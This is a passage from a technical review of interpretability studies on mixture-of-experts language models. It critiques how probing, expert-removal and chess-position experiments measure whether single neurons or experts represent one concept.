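Selection alone could therefore produce both the reported advantage of mixtures over dense models and the reported advantage of sparser routing. Real experts' scores are not independent, so the true bias is probably smaller than if they were. But the sparser mixtures in this study also have more experts to choose from, so the trend is hard to attribute to sparsity.

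### Testing only the tokens that reach an expert

Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. This is reasonable for describing the expert, because its neurons never run on other tokens. For example, a neuron that would respond to both digits and French verbs is effectively a digit neuron if no French verbs reach it.

But the filter also changes the mix of tokens. Suppose an expert receives 450 tokens with digits and 50 without. A probe that always answers "digit" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95, even if the neuron it uses carries no information. On the balanced tokens of a dense layer, the same probe would have an F1 of only 0.67. The paper describes balancing the tokens before the filter, not after it. Picking the expert with the highest F1 could therefore favor experts that receive mostly one kind of token. Such an expert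 would score well with one neuron and hardly better with 64, the pattern that Herbst and colleagues interpret as evidence of monosemantic neurons.

The filter also hides how widely a concept is spread across experts. If 20 experts each receive some of the digits and each has its own digit neuron, all 20 can score perfectly. Herbst and colleagues counted the experts in each layer that reached at least 95% of the best expert's score for a concept, and found dozens in some layers of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. A neuron in the best expert may reliably indicate the concept when that expert runs but miss most of the concept's other occurrences.

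### Controls that would settle the question

The study's comparisons control for the amount of computation and, in the OLMo family, for the total number of parameters. Testing on held-out tokens guards against probes that memorize their training examples. These controls don't address the number of candidates or the mix of tokens.

Researchers could choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples after routing. They could also divide the neurons in each dense layer into random groups, such as 64 groups of 172 neurons for OLMo-7B, and report the best group. Applying OLMoE's token filter to those groups would show whether the filter alone raises their scores. If mixtures still did better, their neurons would probably be closer to standing for one concept each.

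To show that sparser routing causes units to stand for one concept, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in how many experts they run. For example, they could compare a model that runs two of its 64 experts with one that runs 16 of 64. Both models would have the same number of stored neurons and the same data and training.

Clean neurons can also appear without any routing. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the active neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks specialize in one cluster of inputs. Many of those neurons are monosemantic, which the paper defines as getting more than half of their activation energy from that cluster. The threshold is lenient, but the result means that finding clean neurons in a mixture doesn't show that the router produced them.

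### Monet's 262,144 experts

Another approach is to design a model to be readable from the start. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built language models with 262,144 experts per layer, hoping that each expert would be narrow enough to represent one concept.

Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet assembles them from parts. A layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can combine with any second half, giving 512 × 512 experts. In one version, expert (i, j) computes

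E_ij(x) = V_j φ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j,

where φ is the square of ReLU. Another version splits the experts into left and right halves. The router scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the results, so halves with gates of 0.6 and 0.5 form an expert with a gate of 0.3. Training penalizes both uneven use of the halves and undecided gates.

Monet's experts therefore aren't independent, and each is closer to a combination of two choices than to a separate store of knowledge. In the first version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each first half has 16 hidden units, so a layer has 8,192, each shared by 512 experts.

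Both versions performed slightly worse than ordinary models. The left-right version with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters and the same training data. At about 4 billion parameters, the scores were 51.1% and 52.0%. The other version scored about two points below the ordinary model at both sizes.

Park and colleagues also inserted a sparse autoencoder into Gemma 2 2B, which cut the model's score from 57.1% to 47.3%. That drop measures how much information the autoencoder's reconstruction loses. Anyone who only wants to read the features can run the autoencoder alongside the model, which leaves the model's performance unchanged.

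### Removing knowledge from Monet

Park and colleagues tested whether Monet separates kinds of knowledge by removing experts and measuring what the model could no longer do. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice its probability for any other. On average, about 2% of the experts qualified for each of 14 subjects.

Removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy on that subject's MMLU questions by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points, with an average of 2.7. Accuracy on most other subjects changed by less. The effect is selective but small, although accuracy had little room to fall, since the model scored about 35% on the whole exam and guessing would score 25%. Some results also depend on few questions. The 4.1-point drop in engineering amounts to six questions out of 145.

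The results for programming languages were much stronger. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and measured how often at least one of 100 attempts solved a problem:

| Experts removed | Change in that language | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

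Without its Python experts, the model answered one Python problem with a shell script and another with the start of a C program. Removing the 4.1% of experts whose use correlated most with toxic text lowered the chance of a toxic continuation after toxic prompts from 93% to 77%, without lowering the average benchmark score.

These interventions show that Monet's routing separates languages and, to some extent, subjects. But Park and colleagues removed thousands of experts at once in each test, including 57,162 across the model for Python, so the results don't show that a single expert stands for one concept.

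The evidence that single experts stand for one concept consists of selected examples. One expert responds to the names of US states, and another to the "Bay" in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues label a third "Bay Areas", but seven of its ten strongest examples are the word "Water", mostly in the names of water authorities, including ones in El Paso and Portland. They also had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts. It described its cartilage expert as representing a thin, protective membrane. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't evaluated such descriptions quantitatively.

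### MoE-X and known chess positions

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) designed a model, MoE-X, to have interpretable neurons. They treat a mixture-of-experts layer as one very wide feed-forward block in which most neurons are inactive. To keep more neurons inactive, MoE-X uses ReLU in the experts and a router that favors experts with few active neurons.

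Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of sparse routing, so the router estimates the count from each expert's weights. The estimate assumes that the inputs to an expert's neurons follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected share of active neurons is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If μ/σ is −1 for one expert and −2 for another, the estimates are 16% and 2.3%, and the router ranks the second expert higher.

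Yang and colleagues tested the neurons in models trained to predict the text of chess games. Chess is useful because the moves determine the position of every piece, so researchers know which properties a neuron could represent. Coverage is calculated by finding the best F1 that any single neuron achieves for each of many board properties, then averaging those scores. Reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons together.

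| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left-right version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the gain in coverage comes from using a mixture of experts, since the ordinary Switch design scores almost as well as MoE-X. The gain in reconstruction comes mainly from the ReLU experts. A mixture with ReLU experts and a standard router reached 0.829, and the new router raised this only to 0.840.

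This comparison has the same selection problem as the probing study. Each model runs 4,096 neurons per token in this layer, but the Switch and MoE-X mixtures store 16,384, so their coverage scores are based on the best of four times as many neurons. Width alone can have a large effect on coverage. In an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder on a narrower model with a similar total size.

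Monet scored below the dense GELU model on both measures. This doesn't contradict the removal experiments, because the chess test scores hidden neurons, while Park and colleagues removed combinations of halves.

On ordinary text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 Small and 18.4 for a Switch model of the same size. MoE-X did better than the dense GPT-2 but used more parameters per token, 180 million against 124 million. The medium MoE-X did better than the medium Switch model on two of four test sets and worse on the other two, so the changes for readability did little harm to performance.

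To score how readable the neurons were on text, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe 1,000 random neurons and then used the descriptions to predict which passages activated them. The small MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small. The medium MoE-X beat the same autoencoder, but it is also larger than GPT-2 Small, which may explain the difference.

### Experts with a single neuron

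*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* goes further and gives each expert just one neuron. Such an expert is called rank-1 because it reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction:

E_i(x) = u_i · SiLU(d_i · x).

Here each expert reads the direction d_i and writes the direction u_i. The model has 1,024 of these experts in each of eight layers. Each expert has a position in a 64-dimensional space. The router maps a token to a point in the same space and picks the experts whose directions from the origin are closest to the token's. People can therefore look up which experts lie near each other without running any text through the model.

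The paper calls these experts "monosemantic by construction", but its own inspection found otherwise. The researchers looked at the ten words that each expert's output promoted most:

| Kind of expert | Share |
|---|---|
| Specialist, with all ten words in one category, such as "before", "after" and "prior" | 15% |
| Reads one kind of concept and writes another, such as verb stems and word endings | 8% |
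| Mostly very common words and stray symbols | 12% |
| Moderately polysemantic | 65% |

Superposition is still possible with a single direction. The researchers judged the categories by hand. They also looked only at outputs, so an expert that promotes words for time might run on many unrelated inputs.

They also blocked some of the specialists. Blocking one temporal expert lowered the probability of words about time by 34%, and blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking experts for numbers and for words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect either, but this is a weak control because the router chooses only a handful of the 1,024 experts, so a random one was probably not running. A better control would be to block other experts that were running.

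The model with the geometric router had a perplexity of 33.9, slightly worse than the 32.8 of a version with an ordinary linear router. Both had only 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia articles. Steering worked about as well in the linear version, so the geometric router makes experts easier to find but not necessarily easier to control.

### Clean neurons without clean routing

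Herbst and colleagues argue that an expert should have one describable role if each of its neurons stands for one concept and the router sends it related tokens. The first condition isn't enough by itself, because the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert could stand for 1,024 unrelated concepts. Lasy and colleagues call routing monosemantic only if a single concept or domain explains it, so their definition applies to the router rather than the neurons.

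Routing can also follow a clear rule without making each neuron stand for one concept. A hash router, for example, sends every "the" to the same expert, but the neurons inside that expert may still respond to many things. MoE-X has a clear rule too, which is to pick experts whose neurons it predicts will be mostly inactive, but a reader can't use that rule to work out what a token is about.

Neurons might be more specific than routing because an expert's neurons receive the whole hidden state, while the router responds to only a small part of it. Ye and colleagues used the 2% of hidden-state dimensions with the largest activations to predict a token's top expert, and were right 38–78% of the time. With the same number of randomly chosen dimensions, they were right 1–4% of the time. They conclude that a single routing decision is too coarse to express a fine distinction.

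The toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues show the gap with known features. In networks with ten experts, the experts that stored exactly one feature without superposition ran on 9.6% of all inputs. They ran on 18% of inputs that contained their feature along with others, and on 67% of inputs that contained only their feature. The feature made its expert more likely to run, but when other features were present, they usually caused the input to be routed to a different expert.

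Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a similar gap in six language models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and listed the top 6.25% for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Lists from two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their neurons. Lists from different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with the roughly 6% that random lists would share.

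These neurons were spread over experts that served several subjects. For each subject, Zhou and colleagues identified experts with an unusually large share of the neurons that appeared only on that subject's list. The router favored those experts only moderately, sending them a share of the subject's tokens that was 4 to 26 percentage points higher than their share of other subjects' tokens. The top neurons also depended on format. Multiple-choice questions and ordinary text on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

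A subject is much broader than a concept, and Zhou and colleagues didn't compare mixtures with dense models, so their results don't show that routing made neurons more likely to stand for one concept. The results do suggest that a record of active neurons would identify the subject better than a record of chosen experts. The neuron record would be far longer, though, because the eight experts that OLMoE runs in each layer contain 8,192 neurons, as many as a whole feed-forward block of the dense OLMo-1B.
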